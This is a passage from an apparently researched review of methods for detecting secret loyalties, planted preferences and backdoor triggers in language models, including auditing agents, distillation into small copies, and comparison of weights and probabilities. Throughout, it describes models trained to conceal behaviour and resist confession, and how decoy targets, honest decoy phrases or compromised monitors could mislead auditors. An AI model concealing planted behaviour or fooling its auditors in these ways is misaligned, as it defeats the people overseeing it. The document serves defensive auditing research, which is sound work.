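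Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training models either on conversations that demonstrated it or on invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a milder and a stronger method. Before this second step, the models trained on documents admitted their behaviour in about 51% of answers to probing questions, compared with about 9% for those trained on demonstrations. This supports the idea that direct questions failed on the Qwen models because their training had shown them what to do without describing it. After the stronger method, both groups of models confessed in 2% of answers or fewer.

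The investigating agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. It listed up to ten guesses at the end of each run, which counted as a success if any guess was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The most useful tools had a second language model write a wide range of prompts for a simple technique and return all the answers together. Success rose to 58.0% when the tested model continued plain text, 53.2% when it wrote the user's messages, and 51.6% with prefilling. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than chat, partly because it seldom used them. The gains from the tools came mostly from models trained on documents. On the hardest models, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on chat by more than about two percentage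 points.

Tools that examine or alter a model's internal activity helped with some behaviours. On one set of models that gave sceptical answers about AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight when it could see which internal features were active, because several of those features concerned AI governance. But overall, these tools did worse than the best prompting methods.

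The models that praised Anthropic employees are the closest match to a secret loyalty with an unknown activation condition. The agent rarely identified them when it could only chat with them. When it had the models write users' messages, they wrote messages from people who introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. The agent then introduced itself the same way, and the praise appeared. With the tool for generating users' messages, it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the milder training.

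An auditor could use this method to find a principal's name without a list. Lamerton and Roger's version found nothing at the first three levels, but they made only 30 attempts per level and asked about loyalties, while the AuditBench tool generated many kinds of conversation. Matched non-targets might weaken the method, because a model trained on extremists who support A and on others who support similar politicians could produce users of both kinds, and the auditor would still have to test each name. False targets would add names that passed the test.

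### Why one behaviour per model is not enough

None of the AuditBench models had a second planted behaviour to distract the agent from the first. The scoring would also count an agent as successful if it listed a true target and four false ones among its ten guesses, even though it could not tell which of the five was real.

Some evidence suggests that a false target would work well on such an agent. In one set of runs, Sheshadri and colleagues let the agent read summaries of Petri's earlier conversations with the model. Petri's standard instructions mostly concern sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours involve. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to follow up Petri's suggestions. On the models with a strong planted concern for animal welfare, successes fell from 60 out of 64 runs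 to 37. The summaries helped with some other behaviours, but the success rate across all models was 30.9%, lower than with chat alone.

These false leads were accidental. A decoy planted by an attacker would be more distracting, because the agent would test it and find a real effect.

The agents also flagged things nobody had planted. One tool altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the altered models often generated false confessions. Agents with this tool investigated those confessions and succeeded in only 22.3% of runs. The researchers also did not remove the original Llama model's existing oddities, so an agent can report a genuine problem unrelated to the planted one.

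AuditBench cannot show how often this would happen in an ordinary audit, because all 56 of its models have a hidden behaviour and the agent is told to find one. A fairer test would include untouched models, to measure false alarms, and models with several planted loyalties of equal strength. Auditors would name every loyalty they found and then say which one they thought was the true target, and the two answers would be scored separately.

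### What researchers propose to build

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, the paper behind the research agenda, calls loyalties' having specific principals a "tractable defensive foothold". The agenda proposes sets of tests for particular principals, in situations where their interests are at stake, with matched controls. This would make the swap test a standard part of audits. The agenda also proposes training more models with artificial loyalties, including broad ones. Lamerton and Roger's models do one kind of thing in one kind of situation, whereas a broadly loyal model would look for opportunities to help its principal in every conversation and choose how to do so. Auditors would have more chances to catch such a model, but no fixed behaviour to look for.

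*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, recommends contests between a team that plants a loyalty and a team that tries to detect it. If the detectors keep losing, the organisers give them more help, for example by letting them test for the exact loyalty planted. Forethought suggested in January 2026 that audits without access to the weights could probably catch a secret loyalty in current models. Lamerton and Roger's results make that look optimistic for narrow loyalties, since their auditors mostly failed even when given the politician's name. In a contest with false targets, telling the detectors which loyalty to test for would remove the hardest part of the problem.

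The agenda warns that an attacker might compromise the monitoring software too. It cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety filter. It therefore advises governments to buy AI systems from several suppliers, and to get the tools for testing each model from someone other than its supplier. Banerjee similarly suggests having models from different companies check one another's work, because one attacker is unlikely to have compromised them all. The models' disagreements could reveal several planted preferences at once, but would not show which of them the attacker cared about.

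Methods that look inside the model are more promising, according to the agenda and to Lamerton and Roger. An auditor with the weights could check whether the model's internal activity represents one person's interests as a reason to act, and compare this with the activity for similar people. However, a model also contains a lot of information about famous people to whom it has no loyalty, and according to the agenda, this information may be hard to distinguish from loyalty.

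## Comparing a suspect model with its base model

An auditor who has both the suspect model and its base model can compare them to cancel out most of the information about famous people and popular products, because both models contain it. This leaves the changes made by later training, and the auditor does not have to guess their subject first.

Suppose that at some point in an ordinary sentence, the base model gives the word "kettle" a probability of 0.1% and the suspect model gives it 0.2%. In a thousand answers from each model, an auditor would expect to see the word once from the base model and twice from the suspect, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. An auditor who can read the probabilities sees the doubling directly and can check every other word in the vocabulary at the same time. If "kettle" rises like this in thousands of unrelated sentences, it will appear near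 the top of a list of words ranked by how much their probability rose, even if the auditor had no reason to suspect it.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained a model to mention whales whenever a prompt contained a certain code. Without the code, the model mentioned whales in none of its test answers. But when they compared its probabilities with the base model's on ordinary web text, "whale" ranked first among more than 72,000 words.

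### The stealth window

*Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for detecting preferences that auditing agents usually miss. The researchers planted these preferences with a version of subliminal learning. The teacher was a three-billion-parameter Llama model given a system prompt such as "If asked what your favorite soda is, always answer Fanta". The student learned to match the teacher's probabilities while continuing lists of numbers. In other models, the researchers planted a preference for owls.

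During training, the researchers tracked how often the student named the target in answers to 50 questions about the subject, such as its favourite animal, and in answers to 60 unrelated questions. The rate rose first on the questions about the subject and later on the unrelated ones. They took their suspect models from the period between the two rises, which they call the stealth window. In this window, the model already has the preference, but its spillover into unrelated answers is no higher than at the start. The Fanta model named Fanta in half of its answers about soft drinks.

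### A small adapter that imitates the suspect

Next, the auditor makes the base model imitate the suspect. As a language model processes text, each layer stores numbers for every token, and the model uses them to generate the next token. Talaei and colleagues add a block of such numbers, called a cartridge, in front of every prompt, as if the model had already processed 16 extra tokens. Training sets these numbers directly, so they need not correspond to real words. The base model's weights stay the same.

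The researchers trained the cartridge on 5,000 everyday instructions that had nothing to do with the planted preferences. Let *S*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the suspect gives to the next word *y* after the text *x*, and *A*(*y* | *x*) the probability from the base model with the cartridge. Training minimises the average over *x* of

Σ *S*(*y* | *x*) × log(*S*(*y* | *x*) / *A*(*y* | *x*))

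where the sum runs over all possible next words. This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

The auditor then questions the base model fitted with its cartridge instead of the suspect model. The method relies on this copy showing the preference more readily than the suspect does, because a perfect copy would be no easier to audit.

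### Why a limited copy might exaggerate the bias

Let *B*(*y* | *x*) be the base model's probability. The shift that the suspect's training produced is

Δ(*y*, *x*) = log *S*(*y* | *x*) − log *B*(*y* | *x*)

up to a constant that does not affect the argument. If φ(*y*, *x*) is the shift that the cartridge produces, and both shifts are small, the quantity above is approximately

½ Σ *B*(*y* | *x*) × (Δ(*y*, *x*) − φ(*y*, *x*))²

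Because the errors are squared, a cartridge with little capacity reduces the total error most by copying the largest patterns that recur across many prompts. Suppose the suspect differs from its base in two unrelated patterns, one of size 3 and one of size 1, and the cartridge can hold only one. Copying the larger pattern leaves a squared error of 1, while copying the smaller leaves 9.

Talaei and colleagues assume that the shift has two parts, Δ = Δ_bias + Δ_res. The bias consists of a few strong patterns that make the same words more likely across prompts. The residual contains everything else that training changed, spread over many weak patterns. They argue that in a stealthy model, the residual also offsets the bias on unrelated prompts, so the bias does not show there. A small cartridge would keep the bias but lose much of the residual that hides it.

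They measure this with the bias concentration ratio. Let *b*(*x*) be the total shift on the words that express the bias, such as "owl", and *b*ₖ(*x*) the same total when only the *k* strongest patterns remain. Then

BCR(*k*) = average of *b*ₖ(*x*) / average of *b*(*x*)

with both averages taken over ordinary prompts. For example, suppose the bias raises the owl words by 5 on such prompts and the residual lowers them by 4, so the suspect shows a rise of only 1. A cartridge that copies all of the bias and a quarter of the residual shows a rise of 4, and the ratio is 4. A cartridge with room for everything brings the ratio back to 1, while one that is too small loses part of the bias itself. The theory therefore predicts that a medium-sized cartridge will work best.

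The measurements support only part of this account. In an owl model, the eight strongest patterns contained 86% of the owl signal but only 51% of the total shift, so the bias was concentrated, as the researchers had assumed. But dropping the residual weakened the owl signal slightly, to 86% of its original strength. If the residual had been hiding the signal, dropping it should have made the signal stronger.

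The researchers' second explanation is that training may be reconstructing the instruction that planted the bias. A system prompt affects a model through the same kind of stored numbers that make up a cartridge, so a cartridge at least as long as the prompt could in principle reproduce its effect exactly. This would help explain why small size was not enough on its own. When the researchers used LoRA adapters instead of cartridges on the Fanta model, the smallest gave a detection rate of 37%, and no larger one exceeded 47%.

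If the second explanation is right, the method may work less well on preferences planted in other ways. Talaei and colleagues did not test poisoned examples, triggers or direct weight changes, and they acknowledge that these may not produce such a compact shift.

### How much detection improved

The researchers had Petri, the automated auditing agent, audit each model in 30 separate sessions. They rewrote Petri's instructions to make it ask short, isolated questions and look for an unusual preference. The instructions did not reveal the subject. A session counted as a success only if Petri named owls or Fanta, so a finding that the model seemed to like animals was a failure.

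The table shows the share of successful sessions. The last two columns are for copies that the researchers made with a LoRA adapter or by training all the weights.

| Base model and preference | Suspect | Cartridge | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, owls | 37% | 70% | 10% | 17% |
| Llama, Fanta | 33% | 100% | 47% | 47% |
| Qwen, owls | 12% | 40% | 7% | 23% |
| Qwen, Fanta | 8% | 47% | 7% | 3% |

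The AuditBench agent did worse than Petri, but its success rate on Llama also rose, from 13% to 30% for owls and from 17% to 67% for Fanta. On Qwen, a four-billion-parameter model, Petri still missed the preference in more than half of its sessions with the cartridge.

The other copies did learn the preference. On Llama, they named Fanta in 70% to 74% of answers about soft drinks, compared with 80% for the cartridge. Talaei and colleagues think these copies had enough capacity to also learn the suspect's reticence on other subjects.

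In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) found a similar effect when they trained fresh copies of Llama on the answers of AuditBench models that had learned to hide their behaviour. When asked directly, the copies disclosed this behaviour up to 65% of the time on average, compared with 22% for the original models, although some copies disclosed it less often as training continued.

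Cartridges of 16 tokens worked better than those of 4, 8, 32 or 64. The researchers suggest that an auditor try all five sizes and report the strongest result. This is sensible when the best size is unknown, but picking the strongest of five results also makes a false alarm more likely.

The wording of the planted instruction made little difference. When the system prompt described an owl or Fanta without naming it, Petri succeeded in every session with the cartridge. It also succeeded in 29 of 30 sessions when the description of the owl was 272 tokens long, 17 times the length of the cartridge.

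The preference also survived further training. The researchers trained an owl model on maths problems until its score on a maths test rose from 68.5% to 78.5%. The model still named owls in 92% of its answers about favourite animals, down from 94%. Petri detected the preference in 28 of 30 sessions with a cartridge.

### Why one positive session is not enough

Talaei and colleagues warn against flagging a model because a bias appears in a single session. In about a quarter of sessions, Petri concluded that the model favoured nuclear energy, a bias nobody had planted. In about 60% of those sessions, this was its only conclusion. With a one-in-four chance per session, an auditor who ran ten sessions would have a 94% chance of seeing the false finding at least once.

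They therefore count how many independent sessions find the same preference. If a quarter of sessions with the Fanta suspect produced the nuclear finding, an auditor would see about eight reports of nuclear energy and ten of Fanta, and would have little reason to choose one over the other. With the cartridge, all 30 sessions named Fanta.

The researchers report no test on a model fine-tuned without a planted preference, so the experiments do not show how often the method would raise a false alarm. Petri's instructions also stated that the model had a hidden preference, which encourages the agent to find one.

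### Other comparisons and the access they need

Training on a narrow subject leaves traces in a model's internal activity, even when the model reads unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 33 fine-tuned models and their originals on the first few tokens of 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in activity. They then translated this difference into words. Adding it to the model's activity as it wrote made the output resemble the training data.

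An agent that had these results and could ask each model five questions identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the results identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. Training on lists of numbers had given one of the models a preference for cats, and the agent with the results identified this without asking the model anything.

These traces depend heavily on how narrow the training was. They weakened markedly when the researchers added one unrelated document for every ten on the subject. With equal amounts of both, the agents mostly failed to identify anything more specific than the broad topic. A company's fine-tuning data is usually much more varied than the data used for these test models, so the 91% is probably too optimistic for an ordinary audit.

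*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares only the models' output scores for each possible next word. At 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts, the method lists the 100 words whose scores fine-tuning raised most. It then counts how often each word appears across these lists. On one group of models, it found more relevant words than the comparison of internal activity did, including when there was twice as much unrelated data as data on the subject.

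Petrowitsch and colleagues also compared the models' weights. Their best method finds the main directions in which training changed the weights and estimates which words each direction makes more likely. It ranked a word for the planted behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 tests. The exception was a model trained to criticise Elon Musk and to discuss 20 other public figures (matched non-targets) neutrally. The first negative word for that model ranked 20th. The non-targets did not completely hide the negativity, but words such as "broken" and "promises" do not identify the person being criticised. Each kind of comparison also failed on some models that the researchers had designed to evade it.

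An auditor who has only the two models' answers can do much less. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) examines a model fine-tuned to assume that its user is a woman. Neither of the two methods tested found this assumption, but both reported that the answers had become shorter and worse.

| What the auditor compares | Access to the suspect | Access to the base model | Main weakness |
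|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Text | Text | Misses anything that does not appear in answers |
| Output scores (Kocher and colleagues) | Scores for possible next words | Scores for possible next words | May need text on the right subject |
| A small copy (Talaei and colleagues) | Probabilities of next words | Weights | Tested only on preferences planted through a system prompt |
| Internal activity (Minder and colleagues) | Weights | Weights | Unrelated training data weakens the trace |
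| Weights (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | Weights | Weights | Large legitimate changes may hide the planted one |

Some comparisons with a base model still require the auditor to know what to look for. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) measures whether fine-tuning made a model more biased towards chosen groups. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains only 3% to 10% of a model's weights. A model that already has a hidden behaviour usually learns faster than a control to show it openly, but the auditor has to supply examples of that behaviour.

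All these methods find what training changed, but the change may be harmless. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one model to stop refusing when a trigger was present, and a control to refuse with or without the trigger. In one version of this test, the comparison ranked words about refusing just as high for the control as for the first model. Similarly, fine-tuning a shop's assistant on the shop's own catalogue would make "kettle" more likely without making the assistant favour any seller.

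### The loudest bias may come first

Talaei and colleagues planted one preference in each model. Suppose the kettle seller plants a preference for the kettle brand and a much stronger one for an airline. If the method works because the cartridge has limited capacity, a small cartridge will mostly copy the airline preference, just as it copied the pattern of size 3 in the earlier example. Petri would then report the airline in repeated sessions. Counting repeated findings protects an auditor against chance results but not against a false target, because that would repeat too.

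Petri's instructions would make this mistake more likely. They described the bias as one specific preference, and the scoring recorded only one finding per session, so an agent that had confirmed the airline preference would have no reason to keep looking.

This is an inference from how the method works. As of early December 2026, no published follow-up seems to have tested the method on a model with several planted preferences. The closest evidence comes from Kocher and colleagues, who examined a model that had been trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI scoring systems reward, such as the belief that they reward chocolate in recipes, and had also learned to hide these beliefs.

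One pass over ordinary web text found words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. "AI", common to all the beliefs, was among the most strongly raised words at 61% of the positions tested. The highest-ranked word specific to one belief was "Kotlin", a programming language, at 15%. This pass would have missed a manipulator's true target if it was among the beliefs that left no visible trace. Nobody had varied the strength of the beliefs, so the test cannot show whether the missed ones were simply weaker.

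Legitimate training might hide a planted preference in the same way. Backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data in the models that Petrowitsch and colleagues built. They warn that in a large fine-tune on mostly legitimate data, the strongest changes might all come from that data, though they did not test this. Minder and colleagues could still easily detect a narrow subject trained last when they compared the model with a version from before its general chat training. An attacker could therefore try to hide a broad political leaning by training the model last on a narrow decoy, such as a brand of soft drink.

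An auditor can make a less visible preference easier to detect by changing the text. When Kocher and colleagues used multilingual text, words for colours rose to the top, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. Maths problems brought up "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities. Text about kitchens should likewise strengthen the signal from the kettle relative to the airline. The auditor would have to choose broad subjects but would not need to list brands.

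Kocher and colleagues also tried sorting the raised words into groups that tend to rise in the same places. On a model trained on false facts about both cakes and code comments, this sorting produced one group about baking and another about programming. The method might separate a kettle from an airline, but it would probably have more trouble with a kettle and a lamp, since shopping questions could raise words about both.

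The auditor could also remove each preference from the comparison after finding it. For the airline preference, the auditor could give the base model a system prompt that produces the same preference, then train a new cartridge on the remaining difference between the models. If the prompt matched the airline preference closely, the kettle preference would be the strongest pattern left. A poor match would leave part of the airline preference in the difference. None of these studies tried this method.

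Even a complete list of preferences would not identify the true target, because the manipulator decides how strong each one is. But a very strong false target would be more likely to affect unrelated answers, where an ordinary audit could catch it and prompt a closer look.

To test this, researchers could plant preferences for Fanta and owls in the same model, keep the Fanta preference constant, and vary the owl preference from equally strong to ten times as strong. As controls, they would need models with each preference alone and an honestly fine-tuned model. They should tell the agents that there may be no preference, one or several. If limited capacity explains the method's success, Fanta should become harder to detect as the owl preference grows, and a larger cartridge should partly reverse this. If the cartridge reconstructs the planted instruction, both preferences should appear together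 when a single system prompt planted them. Repeating the test with poisoned examples would show whether either result holds when there is no system prompt to reconstruct.

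## Finding a trigger phrase among trained decoys

An auditor who compares a suspect model with its base model may also learn when a planted behaviour appears. Suppose a shopping assistant gives balanced advice about kettles but always recommends the seller's brand when a request contains the words "copper lantern". An auditor who doesn't know this trigger could ask about kettles for months without seeing the bias. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) tried to read such triggers directly from the weights of models that had also learned to ignore similar phrases. Both the true target and the decoys in this experiment are therefore phrases.

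### Five honest phrases for every trigger

Khilar fine-tuned small open models to answer questions about capital cities. The user often suggested an answer, and the models learned to give the correct one regardless, unless the question began with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:". In training examples with the trigger, the answer agreed with whatever the user had suggested. For example, if a user thinks the capital of Peru is Quito, such a model answers Lima, but it answers Quito when the same question begins with "Quartz ledger:". A typical backdoored model followed the wrong suggestion on nearly every triggered question and answered about 88% of ordinary questions correctly.

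Five other phrases, all matched non-targets, appeared in training as often as the trigger, but always with honest answers. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", they were "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:", "Safety ledger:" and "Note:". The experiment had no false targets, because no other phrase made the model agree with wrong answers.

The decoys make the test harder because "Quartz tally:" is just as odd at the start of a geography question as "Quartz ledger:", and both appeared equally often in training. A detector that only identified which unusual phrases the model had learned would find all six but couldn't tell which was the trigger.

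Honest decoys probably also make a trigger harder to find by accident. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that in backdoored models it tested, words other than the original trigger could also cause the harmful behaviour. Training a model to answer honestly after similar phrases should stop many of these other words from working, much as the refusals in Lamerton and Roger's experiment kept a model's loyalty to one politician from spreading to similar politicians.

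### How the method reads the weights

The auditor needs the weights of the suspect model, its base model, and at least six ordinary fine-tunes of that base model, one as a reference and five for calibration. The method never runs the suspect model. It has five steps:

1. **Subtract the trusted weights.** Each layer of a model contains grids of numbers, called matrices, that transform the layer's input. The auditor subtracts the reference model's matrix from the suspect's, which leaves the difference, Δ*W*.
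2. **Find out what each token looks like to that layer.** The vocabulary of SmolLM2, the main model in the experiment, has 49,152 tokens. Earlier layers transform a token before it reaches a later one, so the auditor runs the base model on each token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averages the numbers that arrive at each layer. Call the result *x*(*k*) for token *k*.
3. **Measure how strongly the change acts on each token.** The raw score σ(*k*) is the size of Δ*W* × *x*(*k*), averaged over a group of matrices that read the layer's input. If fine-tuning taught the model to watch for "ledger", these matrices should have changed in a way that affects "ledger" unusually strongly.
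4. **Standardise the score.** The auditor calculates the same score for every pair of clean calibration models, then takes the average μ(*k*) and standard deviation *s*(*k*) for each token. The standard score is *z*(*k*) = (σ(*k*) − μ(*k*)) / *s*(*k*).
5. **Pick one token.** The scan covers two groups of matrices in each of five early layers and keeps each token's highest standard score, with a correction for having ten chances to score highly. It discards punctuation and anything shorter than three letters, then returns the top token.

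*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) provides independent support for reading the early layers. It examines models in which a trigger switches the output to another language, and locates the trigger's representation between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers.

### What standardising repairs

The raw scores are a poor guide because almost any fine-tuning of a given base model strengthens some of the same patterns, and tokens that fit those patterns score highly whatever the training data. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the raw scores of two unrelated clean models, so most of what the ranking measures has nothing to do with a backdoor.

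The following invented figures show how standardising helps with a model whose trigger is "Quartz ledger:".

| Token | Raw score | Average in clean pairs | Standard deviation in clean pairs | Standard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| answer | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| ledger | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 8.0 |
| tally | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.30 | 2.0 |

The raw ranking puts "answer" first, but "answer" scores almost as highly in clean models. The score for "ledger" is much lower but far outside its normal range. In the real experiment, the model's tokenizer split the trigger into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon, and the method ranked "ledger" first among the 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary.

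Khilar tested both raw and standardised scores on three triggers. The standardised scores found a trigger word every time, and the raw scores never did. In an earlier set of tests, raw scores found a trigger word in 11 of 12 SmolLM2 models. But they failed on all three GPT-2-medium models, where standardised scores succeeded every time. Standardising therefore seems to matter most when the auditor moves to a different base model.

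### How much the 14 successes show

Khilar fixed the method in writing before the main test. In all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2 and six on GPT-2-medium, the method's top result was a word or word fragment from the trigger. The 14 models had only six different triggers, because several were repeat training runs. The method also succeeded on six Qwen models, which Khilar left out of the total because Qwen models had learned the task poorly.

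A success means the top token is part of the trigger, but "ledger" is also part of two of the decoys. An auditor who gets "ledger" still has to find the other word in the trigger, then run the model to check that the whole phrase works.

The decoys also make the trigger's words easier to guess. "Quartz" and "ledger" each appear in three of the six phrases, while "tally" and "basalt" each appear in one. A detector that chose one of the six phrases at random, then one of its words, would pick a trigger word half the time and would have about a 1 in 16,000 chance of doing so 14 times in a row. But a detector that picked the most common word in the six phrases would succeed every time without using any information about the model's behaviour.

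Khilar's appendix helps separate these explanations. Some earlier tests used an honest twin as the reference, which is a model trained on the same phrases but with honest answers after all of them. Subtracting the twin should cancel most of the effect of how often each word appeared. The table shows each trigger's rank in three models, where 1 is the most suspicious token.

| Trigger | Best rank of a trigger word | Best rank of a word found only in decoys |
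|---|---|---|
| "Deployment mode:" | 1 in all three | 22 to 338 |
| "Zenith protocol:" | 1 in all three | 497 to 7,417 |
| "Vortex mode:" | 1 in all three | 73 to 179 |
| "Zenith protocol", after the question | 1 in all three | 3 to 103 |

The last row is the fairest test, because in the other three rows the trigger was the most frequent phrase in the training data. When Khilar compared pairs of honest models with each other in that setting, no trigger word ranked higher than 274th, so the method was detecting more than familiarity. But a fragment of the decoy "Nadir protocol" ranked as high as third.

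A real auditor would have no honest twin, since building one requires knowing the phrases. When Khilar instead compared the same three models with an ordinary clean fine-tune, using raw scores, "protocol" ranked first, second and first, and the highest decoy-only word ranked third, eighth and sixth. In two of the three models, a decoy-only word ranked above every piece of "Zenith", so an auditor working down the list to complete the trigger could easily have tried a decoy's word first.

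Repetition alone also moved words far up the list. In comparisons with the base model, "protocol" ranked 18,686th for an ordinary clean fine-tune and 107th for an honest twin.

The method sometimes chose a decoy's word instead of the trigger. In 17 earlier models, its first choice was once "phase", from the decoy "Vortex phase:", and once "capital", from the questions themselves. In another test, it found all six triggers with ordinary references, but returned a decoy's word for two of them when the reference accounted for the added phrases. This suggests that repetition contributed to some of the successes.

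Every trigger in the study had decoys, so the results do not show whether decoys made detection harder. The decoys may even have made it easier by repeating the trigger's words, just as fake accounts are easier for FRAUDAR to find when they all review the same bestsellers. A better test would use every word equally often.

### False alarms and limits

The highest standard score can also be used to test whether a model has a backdoor at all. Khilar set the threshold at the highest score among clean models not used in the calibration. This worked when all the models had the same training settings, but in a wider test it wrongly flagged two of six clean models. Both had a lower learning rate, so each training step changed their weights less. Rescaling every model's changes to a typical size removed both false alarms without missing any of the backdoored models in that test.

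Finding no false alarms in six clean models is weak evidence, because a method that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would have a 5% chance of flagging none of the six. Auditors also rarely know what training settings a suspect model's developer used.

The method finds something that accompanies the trigger, which may not be the part of the model that produces the behaviour. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the model still followed the user's wrong suggestion on 97% of triggered questions. One model whose backdoor no longer worked still had its trigger word at the top of the list. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that in language-switching models, too, internal features that reliably detected the trigger did not always control the output.

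Deleting the recovered word from users' questions reduced the backdoor's average success rate from 100% to 5% across six triggers, without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions. For "Violet ledger:", the rate was still 23%, so part of a trigger may sometimes be enough to activate the backdoor.

The main results cover one artificial task and one kind of misbehaviour, in models with fewer than half a billion weights. The trigger appeared in one training example in eight, far more often than a careful attacker might need. An attacker who knows how the statistic works can also suppress it without weakening the backdoor.

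Khilar did not compare the method with one that runs the suspect model, such as Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner, which searches the model's output for memorised training examples. Khilar reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. But *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that it may miss triggers when a model has been trained not to react to near misses, which is the effect of honest decoys. In a test described in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), only one of 512 texts that a backdoored model produced without a prompt was related to its backdoor.

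### Finding the planted output instead

An auditor can avoid decoy phrases by searching for the output that follows the trigger. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a scanner for backdoors that make a model write one fixed text. A model that learns to write this text after a trigger also learns to predict each word from the words before it, so it tends to continue the text when the scanner supplies the first word, even without the trigger.

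BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of a reply to about 20 ordinary requests. It averages the next-word probabilities across those requests and builds the most likely continuation. One model's planted text began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so choosing the likelier word would have missed the backdoor. In uncertain cases, BAIT also looks one word further ahead. After "We have", the probability of "kidnapped" was 0.99, which was far too high for replies to unrelated requests. BAIT flags a model if the average probability of the words in its best continuation exceeds 0.9.

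Shen and colleagues tested the scanner on 153 models and report an average AUC of 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for five methods that searched for the trigger and the output together. Most of their backdoored models needed two phrases to activate the backdoor and had learned to answer normally when only one was present. These single phrases are also matched non-targets, but they have little effect on the scanner because it doesn't search for the trigger.

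BAIT needs access to the model's word probabilities, and it assumes that the planted text is roughly the same every time. It would probably miss the assistant that praises a kettle in different words for each customer, as well as Lamerton and Roger's models, whose encouragement depended on the conversation.

The weights can also reveal a planted output. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) trained small models to write code that sent web requests to the wrong address after a trigger. A script listed the tokens that the weight changes affected most, and a language model compared this list with a description of what the training was supposed to change. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and seven of 320 clean ones. The training data also contained a control phrase as often as the trigger, always followed by correct code, but the list cannot show either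 phrase.

To check that the reader was not just reacting to unusual words in the training data, Bulut trained 640 more clean models. Their training data included the suspicious addresses as often as the backdoored models' data did, but only in tasks that called for them. The reader flagged five of these clean models, but it missed all 48 backdoored models trained with LoRA adapters. Comparing the suspect model with its base model on six tasks took little compute and let the same reader flag 46 of the original 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 with adapters, so reading the weights had no clear advantage in accuracy.

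Decoy targets would be a harder test for BAIT and Khilar's method. If a model had five working triggers, Khilar's method would still return one token. BAIT keeps only the highest-scoring text, so a planted decoy text could displace the attacker's real target. None of these studies tested decoy targets.

### What the undetectability proofs assume

Mathematicians have proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect, but the proofs mostly concern attackers with more control than someone who adds examples to a training set. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed that an attacker can put a backdoor in any classifier so that nobody with query access alone could feasibly find an input on which it differs from the original. They also proved that some backdoors stay hidden from an auditor who has all the weights, but only in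 simple networks with one hidden layer, and only if the attacker controls the random numbers used in training. Like modern encryption, both results rely on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer. The researchers thought backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably not be undetectable in this sense.

Later proofs cover more realistic networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to image classifiers that are already trained. The attacker edits the weights directly and adds random noise, and the proof again depends on a problem that researchers believe is hard.

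*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that a backdoor is hidden without any such assumption. The weights of the honest and backdoored models follow nearly the same probability distribution, so even unlimited computing power would barely help an auditor tell them apart. However, the first layer must consist of random numbers that training never changes, and the later layers must satisfy strict conditions. The backdoor also makes very different inputs produce almost the same output, whereas a trigger phrase switches on a bias. Bogdanov and colleagues note that another proof does cover language models, but it relies on a way of scrambling programs that is far too inefficient in practice.

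An auditor may have an easier task if they are given a suspicious request and only have to decide whether it contains the trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem, assuming that the trigger is chosen at random rather than by the attacker. An auditor with unlimited computing power can then usually recognise the trigger if the backdoor changes the model's answers rarely enough, given the model's complexity. Even then, under standard cryptographic assumptions, recognising it can be impossible for some kinds of model with realistic computing power.

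Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if a model can learn from labelled examples in poisoned data which inputs should trigger a behaviour, an auditor with as many such examples can learn the same rule by training another model in the same way. Khilar presents the 14 successes as an instance of this principle, but the connection is loose because Khilar's auditor has no labelled examples. Kaneko's proof is more useful after an incident, when investigators have records of requests that did and did not set off the behaviour. Honest decoys would then help them, because a record showing that "Quartz tally:" did nothing narrows down what the trigger could be.

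## Planning an audit across thousands of possible targets

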